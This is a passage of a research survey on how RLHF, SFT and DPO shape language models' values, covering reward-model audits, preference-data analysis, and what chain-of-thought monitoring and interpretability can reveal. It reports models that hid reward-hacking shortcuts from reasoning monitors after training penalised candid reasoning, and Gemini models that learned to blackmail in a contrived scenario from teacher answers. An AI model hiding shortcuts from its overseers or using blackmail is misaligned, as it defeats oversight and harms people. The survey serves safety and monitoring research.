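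Their practical version first replaces each reward with the share of the reference model's answers that it beats, counting ties as half. For A, B and C this gives 0.25, 0.65 and 0.90, and a reward of 200 for C would give the same shares. In their experiments, they estimated these shares from 100 sampled answers per prompt. For best-of-4, they then apply exp(10u) to each share u, which gives about 12, 665 and 8,103. The gap between B and C is now 11 times the gap between A and B, so training concentrates on the very best answers. Finally, they run ordinary PPO with these transformed rewards.

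The same approach can protect against attackers who repeat a request until the model gives a harmful answer, where only the worst of n answers matters. The function −exp(−10u) assigns −0.082, −0.0015 and −0.0001 to A, B and C, so the worst answer, A, stands out instead.

Compared with the strongest existing methods, InfAlign raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summaries, and worst-of-4 win rates by up to 5% on harmlessness. These win rates come from a larger reward model that matched human preferences only about 77% of the time, so the smaller gains are less certain. Developers don't need to know the exact number of samples in advance, because models trained for best-of-4 also beat the alternatives on helpfulness with 2 and 32 samples.

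## What can be read from rewards, data, prompts and written reasoning

Wang, Duan and colleagues judged SFT harder to interpret than RLHF because SFT learns no explicit reward. To test that claim, we have to look at what people can inspect in each method. RLHF produces a reward model, both RLHF and SFT start from a dataset, and prompting starts from a written text. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer.

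### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

A reward model gives any answer a numerical score, so researchers can find out directly what it rewards by scoring many answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a one-token reply. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

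Two reward models from the same developer gave very different results. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code, but its second-lowest went to "homosexuals". The team suspects that words for minority groups appear mainly in rejected training examples, and that reward models therefore learn to give low scores to the words themselves.

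They also took the two sets of lowest scores as evidence that the models had been trained differently, with harmlessness dominating in the first and helpfulness in the second. Their follow-up paper casts doubt on this, because it reports that the developer used the same preference data for both. Researchers can therefore have every score and still misidentify the training behind them.

The team compared the scores with rankings from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average between a reward model and the users was 0.29, which means they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. Between two reward models it was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. Users ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked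 it around 320th. Users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The site's users are not a representative sample, so the 0.29 is weak evidence about humanity in general, but sampling is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

The scores also depend on things unrelated to values. When the team asked for the worst thing instead of the best, the ranking did not simply reverse, and some evasive answers such as "depends" scored well both times. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and on the "worst" prompt this held for eight of the ten models after the team allowed for how positive or negative each word is.

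Wang and colleagues are partly right, because values are easier to read from a reward model than from a fine-tuned language model. Christian and colleagues first tried the word probabilities of fine-tuned language models, and mostly got common openings such as "The" and "A". A reward model avoids this problem because it scores "The" as a complete answer. But outsiders can seldom examine one, and no major laboratory had released a reward model when the study appeared.

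### How much of the reward comes from the base model

Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model on preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the original model remains after this training. They widened the test to 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad dimensions of value: agency, which covers individual goals (with words such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion, which covers relationships (with words such as "love" and "family").

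On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, as we would expect if the scores reflect something like a value. The differences were moderate, with effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

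The top of the rankings matters more because RLHF pushes a model toward it. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, including versions that had only been pre-trained.

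These ten reward models came from several developers, so differences in data or method could have produced some of the gap. The team therefore trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and preference pairs for both. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. They repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second collection. The source of the data made little difference to the gap, but more data narrowed it, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to bring the two models close together.

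A large laboratory may well have enough data to reach the 100,000-pair threshold, since Bai and colleagues used about 318,000 comparisons for Constitutional AI. But the threshold applies to one pair of base models and one contrast between values. When the team added reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, the gap to the other two remained after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between two outside reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their developers had used a technique that deliberately preserves part of the base model.

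This inheritance makes an explicit reward less informative about the people who supplied the labels. It can also affect the tuned model twice, through the reference model and through the reward model. In the RLHF optimum, the odds between two answers are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). Suppose a reference model gives "freedom" 2 to 1 odds over "love", and a reward model built on the same base scores "freedom" 0.5 higher for no reason found in the preference data. With β = 1, the odds become 3.3 to 1. A KL penalty doesn't correct this, because it keeps the tuned model close to a reference model with the same lean.

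### Recovering a reward from a fine-tuned model

SFT also leaves a reward to read, contrary to the other half of the claim. The implicit reward that DPO relies on is the log-ratio ln(q/p), where p and q are the probabilities a model gives an answer before and after training. This log-ratio exists for SFT too, and for any two models that give some probability to the same answers.

In practice the ratio is dominated by noise. A model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens that neither model would ever use in a given place, and their tiny probabilities can differ by huge factors. Christian and colleagues deal with this by weighting the ratio by the average of the two probabilities. They call the result the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

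score(y) = ½ [p(y) + q(y)] × ln(q(y)/p(y))

The care-home question shows the effect of the weighting. This example uses the RLHF model with β = 1 whose reward model wrongly gave a 5 to response D, the long, flattering letter. Suppose a second developer fine-tunes the reference model on the RLHF model's answers until the two models' probabilities match. The last row of the table is a garbled string whose probability has drifted by accident.

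| Response | Before | After SFT | ln(q/p) | Mixture-weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, respect the refusal | 50.0% | 17.0% | −1.08 | −0.361 |
| B, arrange the move | 30.0% | 27.7% | −0.08 | −0.023 |
| C, set out both sides | 20.0% | 50.2% | 0.92 | 0.324 |
| D, flattering letter | 0.1% | 5.0% | 3.92 | 0.101 |
| Garbled string | One in a billion | One in a million | 6.91 | 0.000 |

The plain ratio recovers the gaps between the original rewards exactly (C is 2 above A, and D is 3 above C), but it ranks the garbled string first. The weighted score removes the garbled string and correctly identifies C as the main change in behaviour. However, it also moves D from well above C to well below it. This is a drawback when looking for errors in a reward, because over-optimization later exposes rare answers like D whose reward is far too high.

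The team tested the method by training a known value into a model and checking whether the method could find it. They picked ten words connected with authority, among them "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to give them as answers to questions about the best thing in the world. They trained on 360 question-and-answer pairs and held back nine questions. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning with eight measures. When the test questions had the same chat format as the training data, four of the measures, including the mixture-weighted one, ranked all ten words in their top ten. Without that format, the mixture-weighted measure and one other did best. The team chose the mixture-weighted measure because swapping the two models reverses its ranking.

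This shows that SFT on a value can leave a trace that people can read, but the test was easy. After 50 passes over the data, the model answered every held-out question with one of the ten words, so anyone who asked it a few questions would have noticed. A more realistic test would look for a value that shows up in one answer in a hundred.

They also used the score to compare chat versions of Llama and Gemma directly. In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token, at 0.50, and "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

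Both studies are largely limited to one-word answers to prompts that few people would give a chatbot, such as a request to name the greatest thing ever in one word. There are too many longer answers to score them all, so the 2025 study searched for high-scoring strings by swapping tokens one at a time. It found themes similar to those in the one-word results, but many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical and full of emoji, so they are better evidence about the reward model than about what a tuned model would write. To study real conversations, researchers would have to sample answers and compare their probabilities, which again makes rare answers hard to find.

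The difference between RLHF and SFT is therefore smaller than Wang and colleagues suggest. A reward model has the advantage of being able to score answers nobody has sampled. With SFT, a reader needs the probabilities of two models, which companies with closed models rarely provide, and gets a noisier result. Either way, the reader gets a list of scores and has to guess the reasons for them.

### What the preference data contain

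Researchers can also look for reasons in the labels themselves. Nobody can read a hundred thousand preference pairs and keep the patterns in mind, so researchers have started to summarise them automatically. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reverses Constitutional AI by deriving short written principles from existing preference data. It then has language models label pairs according to those principles to check how well the principles fit the data.

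Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for principles with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks lists of numbers into a few recurring parts, instead of asking a language model to propose them. They represented the meaning of each response as a list of numbers and, for each pair, subtracted one list from the other. From these differences, the autoencoder found 32 features per dataset, about four of which were active in any given pair. A language model then described each feature from examples, in words such as "uses emojis". A regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

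On average, the features captured 67% of a fully trained reward model's improvement over chance. That is a lot for four readable features per pair, but it leaves a third of the improvement undescribed. Some annotators had also explained their choices in writing, and 60% of those explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The features only correlate with annotators' choices, which doesn't prove that annotators cared about them, but a reward model will learn them either way.

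The team applied the method to seven widely used datasets and found that the datasets reflect conflicting values. The table shows how the chance of winning changes when a response has a given feature.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
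| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8% |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1% |

On the care-home question, PRISM's annotators would probably favour response C, which engages with the problem without picking a side, while Reddit's users would probably favour A or B. Developers often mix datasets like these, and the resulting reward depends on how many pairs each source contributed.

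An audit also shows what a model can't learn from a dataset. If both responses in every pair respect the mother's wishes, the labels contain no information about whether people want that. PRISM and Community Alignment gave their annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. Movva and colleagues found that the PRISM pairs differ mostly in tone, style and willingness to answer, because the responses came from 21 different models. The Community Alignment pairs differ more in content, because the responses came from a single model prompted for answers with diverse values. How the responses were generated therefore limited which values the labels could reflect.

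Data that look harmless can also carry a value that nobody intended. In Community Alignment, responses that stress sustainability are 34% less likely to be chosen. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely cause, because three quarters of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The team read examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The choices would look reasonable to a person reading those pairs, but a reward model trained on them could learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it. Similarly, HH-RLHF's annotators marked down expressions of uncertainty, presumably because they wanted help, and a model may learn to sound certain as a result.

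An audit can also lead to a repair. On LMArena, where anonymous visitors vote between two chatbots, the refusal feature picked out pairs in which one model had turned down a harmful request and the other had complied. Visitors overwhelmingly voted for the one that complied. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the safe answer in only 8.9% of cases on a safety test where guessing would get 25%. After the team reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, the figure rose to 46.2%, and scores on mathematics, instruction following and the other parts of the test hardly changed. Nobody could have made that repair from the reward model's scores alone. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which the team ran for comparison, missed the votes against refusals.

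SFT data are harder to audit this way because they contain no rejected answers to subtract. A developer could pair each demonstration with the reference model's own answer to the same prompt, and the features would describe what the demonstrations teach. The team did not try this. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, since the numbers they used to represent meaning probably don't encode correctness.

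### Written principles as targets

A written principle is the easiest target to read, because nobody has to infer it from the scores of a reward model. All three families can use one. A developer can put it in a prompt, use it to choose between answers as in Constitutional AI, or have people write demonstrations that follow it. Some companies publish long documents of principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Outsiders can criticise these documents, and users can compare a model's answers with them.

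The document can't show whether the model follows it. There are usually several steps between the text and the behaviour, and something can go wrong at each. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same written instruction but produced data about different things. In the rubric experiments of Yang and colleagues, the judge that supplied the reward came to score the model's answers far higher than a stronger judge did, even though the criteria were written down.

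The gap is easier to measure with a prompt than with training, because a developer can remove the principle and ask again. The log-ratio works here too, since the model has one probability distribution with the principle in its prompt and another without it. Suppose the instruction to set out both sides changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 50%, 30% and 20% to 10%, 20% and 70%. The implicit rewards of the instruction are then −1.61, −0.41 and 1.25. The instruction has shifted the model towards C, as intended, but 30% of answers still don't follow it.

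High compliance on ordinary questions would not show whether the model has learned the principle or only to agree with whoever is typing. To test this, a tester can have the mother ask the question in one version and an impatient son ask it in another, with the facts unchanged. The advice should stay the same if the model follows the principle, but will change with the speaker if the model has learned to please. Reading the principle would not reveal the difference, and each alternative explanation requires a new pair of questions.

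### What written reasoning reveals, and how training can spoil it

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before answering. This text could include a reason for a particular answer, which scores and labels lack. A model might recommend the care home after writing that the mother has fallen twice, or after writing that the user seems to want permission. A monitor, usually another model, can read the text and flag the second case.

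In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. It also reported that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to weaken this monitoring meaningfully. But the monitoring depends on the model writing down the considerations that actually produce its answer, and the usual training objectives do not require this.

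Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates what happens when training punishes candid reasoning. It analyses an existing training run in which the penalty for reward hacking (earning reward through a shortcut that doesn't do the task) could depend on the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

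Someone judging the run by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement. A filter that discarded every answer whose reasoning admitted to a shortcut would have caught about 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that the reasoning didn't admit to rose from 11 to 46.

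In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave them out of its reasoning, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in shortcuts, since reinforcement learning can produce such a rise without the penalty. The run was also small and was not used for any released model.

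Grading a model's written reasoning doesn't always do visible damage. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The effect probably depends on how much pressure the grading applies and whether the grader reacts to confessions in particular.

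Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning may not be enough to keep the reasoning monitorable. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a reward that misspecifies the task can also make reasoning less monitorable. It also points out that training that grades only the answer can still change the reasoning, because the same model writes both. This weakens the interpretability case for RLHF, since optimising the explicit reward can damage the most readable evidence of what the model learned from it.

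OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, November 2026) examines all the stages of training together. The researchers tracked two abilities that should make monitoring harder: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning shows. The ability to work without written reasoning improved with certain changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the pre-trained model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a perplexity of 8 corresponds to a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Control over the reasoning could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they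 become more intelligent.

The finding about perplexity is the more troubling of the two, because pre-training aims to lower perplexity. A developer can decide not to penalise reasoning, but would find it much harder to give up a better base model. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with less monitorable reasoning, and argues that laboratories should publish the relationship for their own models. Because the effect comes from pre-training, it affects every alignment method, including prompting a frozen model.

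The evidence on control is less settled. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that in two families of open-weight models this ability fell quickly with more post-training. The November study found that reinforcement learning can raise it, though not that it always does. Both results can be true, and the difference may come from the models and kinds of training studied. Control also varies widely between developers' models. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

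Training might also repair the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the answer, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a model answers the care-home question with A half the time and C half the time. The mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69, if the reasoning always makes clear which answer is coming, and zero if the model writes the same polite preamble every time. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so the model has no monitor to learn to fool.

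They tried it on three models, each subjected to a different technique from other researchers that can spoil reasoning: compressing it, training it against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, unsafe answers became easier for monitors to predict. However, reasoning can be informative without being readable, since a private code for "A" and "C" would also score 0.69. The monitors' better predictions suggest that the models didn't use such a code in these tests, though a monitor that predicts an answer correctly may still be wrong about the reason for it.

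## Which training stage changes a model's values, and what changes inside

A finished model shows only the combined effect of its training stages. To separate the effects of each stage, researchers can save copies of the model during training and ask each copy the same questions. They can also compare the copies' activations (the numbers each layer produces) to see what training changed inside the model.

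### Following a model's positions through training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four pre-trained models this way: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They took 550 questions from PRISM, a dataset of prompts from people in 75 countries. The questions covered 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, with 50 questions on each. Each copy answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The team averaged these probabilities over each topic's questions and treated the three averages as the model's value on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

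The "drift magnitude" is the change in one of these numbers over a training stage. On the care-home question, we could count response A (respect the refusal) as support for the mother's independence, B (arrange the move) as opposition and C (set out both sides) as neutral. If a model went from 50% A, 30% B and 20% C to 10% A, 30% B and 60% C, its drift magnitude would be −0.4 for support and +0.4 for neutrality. The "drift time" is the share of the stage's training steps before the number comes close to its highest or lowest point.

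The models' values shifted early in SFT, and the direction depended on the data. Training on WildChat, a set of about 256,000 examples from real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's neutral share on immigration by 0.38. The share was already close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a set of about 47,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 human-written ones, raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. The general pattern was the same in the other models.

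The difference comes from the datasets. Among examples related to the 11 topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Neither dataset's makers set out to teach positions on immigration, but SFT trains a model to imitate whatever the examples contain. Of the 500 neutral WildChat examples the team sorted, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions, so a model trained on them may look even-handed in these measurements mainly because it has learned to avoid the subject.

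The study starts after pre-training, so it can't show how much that stage shaped a model's values. Reward models, at least, inherit some of their value biases from pre-training.

### Preference training on ordinary data

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their SFT models further with PPO, DPO and SimPO, using about 61,000 pairs from each of two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The table shows the largest change in any of the three stances after training on UltraFeedback.

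| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The team calls these changes minimal, but it is fairer to say that preference training on this dataset usually changed values less than WildChat, the more influential of the two SFT datasets. Most of the changes are well below WildChat's 0.38, though several are as large as Alpaca's 0.15, and SimPO's effect on the climate change topic is larger.

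A likely reason is that the two responses in a typical pair take much the same position, so a model can learn little from them about which position to take. The team measured the stance of both responses and found little difference in most pairs, which varied mainly in length, tone and style.

### Preference pairs that take opposite sides

To find out whether the data or the algorithms were responsible, Bhatia and colleagues made pairs that did differ in their values. They had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting the topic and one opposing it. They trained once with the supporting answers marked as preferred and once with the opposing answers marked as preferred. Averaging their appendix figures over all 11 topics gives these changes in the share of answers that took the preferred side.

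| Starting model | Preferred side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3B after WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3B after WildChat | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| After Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| After Alpaca | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

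The last two rows don't name a model because the appendix gives identical magnitudes for Llama and Qwen there, although the drift times differ. One set of magnitudes is presumably a copying error.

The effect of preference training depends on its data. DPO changed the stance on immigration by at most 0.12 with UltraFeedback, but by about 0.5 with the opposed pairs. Preference training can therefore overturn values set by SFT if the responses in each pair differ on those values.

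The team's conclusions about individual algorithms are less secure. They say PPO largely preserves the values from SFT because its KL penalty holds the model near its starting point. That fits the models trained on WildChat, but after Alpaca, PPO moved answers towards opposition by an average of 0.36, more than DPO did. The penalty alone doesn't explain the difference between the two sets of models. It may also arise because PPO can only reinforce answers the model writes during training. A model that has learned to avoid a subject produces few opinions for PPO to reinforce, while Alpaca's models state opinions more readily.

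They also say that DPO strengthens a stance the model already favours but only partly instils one it doesn't. As an example, their main text reports that support for immigration rose by 0.46 when opposition was the preferred side. The appendix shows that opposition rose by 0.46, so the example does fit a partial shift. But on abortion, the opposing share rose by 0.90, close to a complete reversal. On average, the claimed asymmetry appears in Qwen but not in Llama.

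Drift magnitude is also a poor measure of which stance ends up dominant. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 2, ideal DPO would raise response C from 20% to 53% if raters preferred C to A, and would raise A from 50% to 78% if they preferred A to C. C would gain more in the first case than A would in the second (33 percentage points versus 28), but would end up with a lower probability.

Their explanation of β also can't be right as a general account of DPO. They write that a smaller β keeps a DPO-trained model closer to the reference model, and they report an experimental result consistent with this. But in the RLHF objective from which DPO derives, a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model, as they say themselves about PPO. The derivation describes a fully trained model, and β also scales each DPO update, so a short run might behave differently.

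DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which is a bigger problem for comparing the algorithms. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, so it could account for much of DPO's greater effect. SimPO's results support this explanation, because it had little effect despite having no reference model to hold it back. The team attributes this to SimPO's target margin, but changing the margin made almost no difference. Each learning rate follows common practice for its method, so the results describe how developers typically use these algorithms but don't isolate the effect of the loss.

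### The same comparison on Gemini

These models are small by commercial standards. In 2026, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda tested whether something similar holds for a frontier model. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, they took the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only Google's SFT, and compared the results with the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

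The tests covered moral dilemmas, awareness of being tested, unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. They also included a programming task that tempted the model to cheat, and 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The SFT-only and released versions scored very similarly on all of them. The team had not expected this and warns against assuming that it applies to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

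The result extends *Value Drifts* to much larger models and a company's own data, where later training also changed little. But it concerns safety behaviour, not positions on contested questions, and similar overall scores could hide different answers to individual prompts. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pre-training, because both versions had gone through both stages.

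The SFT data may also carry the effects of earlier reinforcement learning, because models often write the example answers. The team's next report, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, tested how traits pass from a "teacher" model to the model trained on its answers. The team studied three traits of Gemini: doubting that the year is 2026, blackmailing someone in a contrived scenario, and expressing negative emotion when a user keeps calling its answers wrong. They trained the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model, and varied which model had written the answers.

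When trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new model doubted the date and resorted to blackmail. It largely did neither when trained on Olmo's original answers. Negative emotion depended more on the prompts than on where the answers came from. Small groups of examples were enough to transfer the first two traits. Using Gemini's answers for just the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date produced date confusion, and using Olmo's answers for those prompts removed it. Switching the answers to 540 role-play prompts had the same effect on blackmail.

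Deleting these groups of answers had almost no effect, and the traits still appeared when the other answers came from Gemini. A developer who finds a bad trait may therefore have to replace the relevant answers with good ones, since a model can still learn the behaviour from the teacher's other answers if they are only removed. This also limits the claim that "SFT drives safety", because SFT may be passing on a trait that reinforcement learning produced in the teacher.

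### Whether SFT memorizes and RL generalizes

If SFT sets many of a model's values, it matters how well that training carries over to new situations. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), an influential paper, tested this with a visual navigation task and a card game in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. In the card game, J, Q and K either all count as 10 or count as 11, 12 and 13. The researchers trained models under one rule and tested them under the other. Reinforcement learning (RL) improved performance under the unfamiliar rule, while SFT made it worse. However, the RL runs started from a model that had already had some SFT, which it needed to produce answers in a consistent format.

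In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast with more ordinary tasks. They trained two models on the same mathematical problems with each method. The table gives accuracy on a mathematics test and two tests of general knowledge.

| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, pre-trained | 26.0% | 20.1% | 78.5% |
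| After SFT | 68.4% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| After RL | 77.0% | 50.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pre-trained | 40.0% | 77.6% | 86.9% |
| After SFT | 69.2% | 30.1% | 79.4% |
| After RL | 71.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% |

The CommonsenseQA results are the most striking, and they show two effects. The 7-billion-parameter model lost most of its ability to answer these questions after SFT but kept it after RL. The 4-billion-parameter model began at 20%, the score expected from guessing among five options, so part of its gain from RL may have come from learning how to answer a multiple-choice test. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also distinguishes between keeping old abilities and acquiring new ones, and points out that many comparisons measure only the first.

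RL has an advantage over SFT in keeping old abilities because it trains on text that the model itself wrote, whereas SFT usually trains on text from another source. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reviews several studies in which RL changed a model's output probabilities less than SFT did and caused less forgetting. In the paper's own experiments, however, ordinary SFT could generalize as well as RL or better when the training data were suitable. The paper also notes that RL often stalls on hard problems if the model has no good demonstrations to start from.

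Later work has mostly confirmed that the difference in generalization comes from the training data. RL might sample dozens of attempts at each problem, while a typical SFT dataset contains one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, removed this advantage in experiments on Qwen models. Giving SFT as many correct solutions as RL had used greatly improved its generalization. Giving both methods the same total number of attempts made SFT generalize as well as RL, and drawing the solutions from a mixture of sources made SFT generalize better. For models that process both images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for the explanation in the data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to close the gap.

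The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that poor generalization after SFT may reflect unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit. It also reports that some techniques for combining SFT and RL appeared to beat the standard sequence of SFT followed by RL partly because of bugs in the training software. Once researchers fixed the bugs, the standard sequence did best. The model that scores best after SFT isn't always the best starting point for RL, and a copy saved earlier in SFT can be better. "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" therefore describes some training recipes fairly well but is a poor general rule.

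All these experiments use tasks with right answers, which is different from generalizing a value. Suppose a developer trains a model to respect the mother's refusal to move. If the value generalizes, the model will also respect a competent patient's refusal of surgery, but we can't predict that from its score on a card game or a science quiz. The value could also generalize too widely, and the model might then defend an adult's choice to drive drunk.

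The evidence on Gemini suggests that SFT can change behaviour well beyond what its examples show. A model that learned to role-play from harmless examples became more willing to blackmail, which memorization can hardly explain. We lack a controlled experiment that teaches one value by SFT and by RL, from equivalent data, and measures how far the value spreads in each case.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

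Behavioural tests show that a model has changed but not where, so researchers look for the change in its activations, mainly with three tools.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one property from a model's activations h:

P(property) = σ(w · h + b)

Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the weighted sum plus b into a probability. Suppose, as in the earlier steering example, that activations have two numbers and average (2, 1) on texts that put independence first and (0, 1.5) on texts that put safety first. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −1 then gives a 73% probability of "independence" for the first average and 27% for the second. If a probe is accurate at one layer but not at another, the property is easier to read at the layer where the probe is accurate.

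With a probe, researchers must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Movva and colleagues used on preference data, needs no labels. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_k

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss makes the reconstruction ĥ accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero (some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest features). Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most and try to name the feature, for example "someone refuses help".

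A crosscoder extends this to two models. It computes one set of features from the activations of both, then reconstructs each model's activations with a separate decoder. Each feature therefore has two directions, one per model, and their lengths show where it matters:

share = length in tuned model / (length in base model + length in tuned model)

A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means the feature is nearly exclusive to the tuned model. For example, a length of 1 in the other model and 3 in the tuned model gives a share of 0.75. If the two directions differ, training has rotated the feature.

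None of these tools alone shows that a feature causes behaviour. A model that reads "my mother refuses to move" will carry that information in its activations, so a probe can find it even if the advice depends only on how determined the user sounds. In the two-number example, the probe would be just as accurate at reading the first number if the model's advice depended only on the second, but changing the first number would not change the advice. To show that a feature causes behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the answers change more than they do after a similar change to randomly chosen features.

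### Six preference methods on three small models

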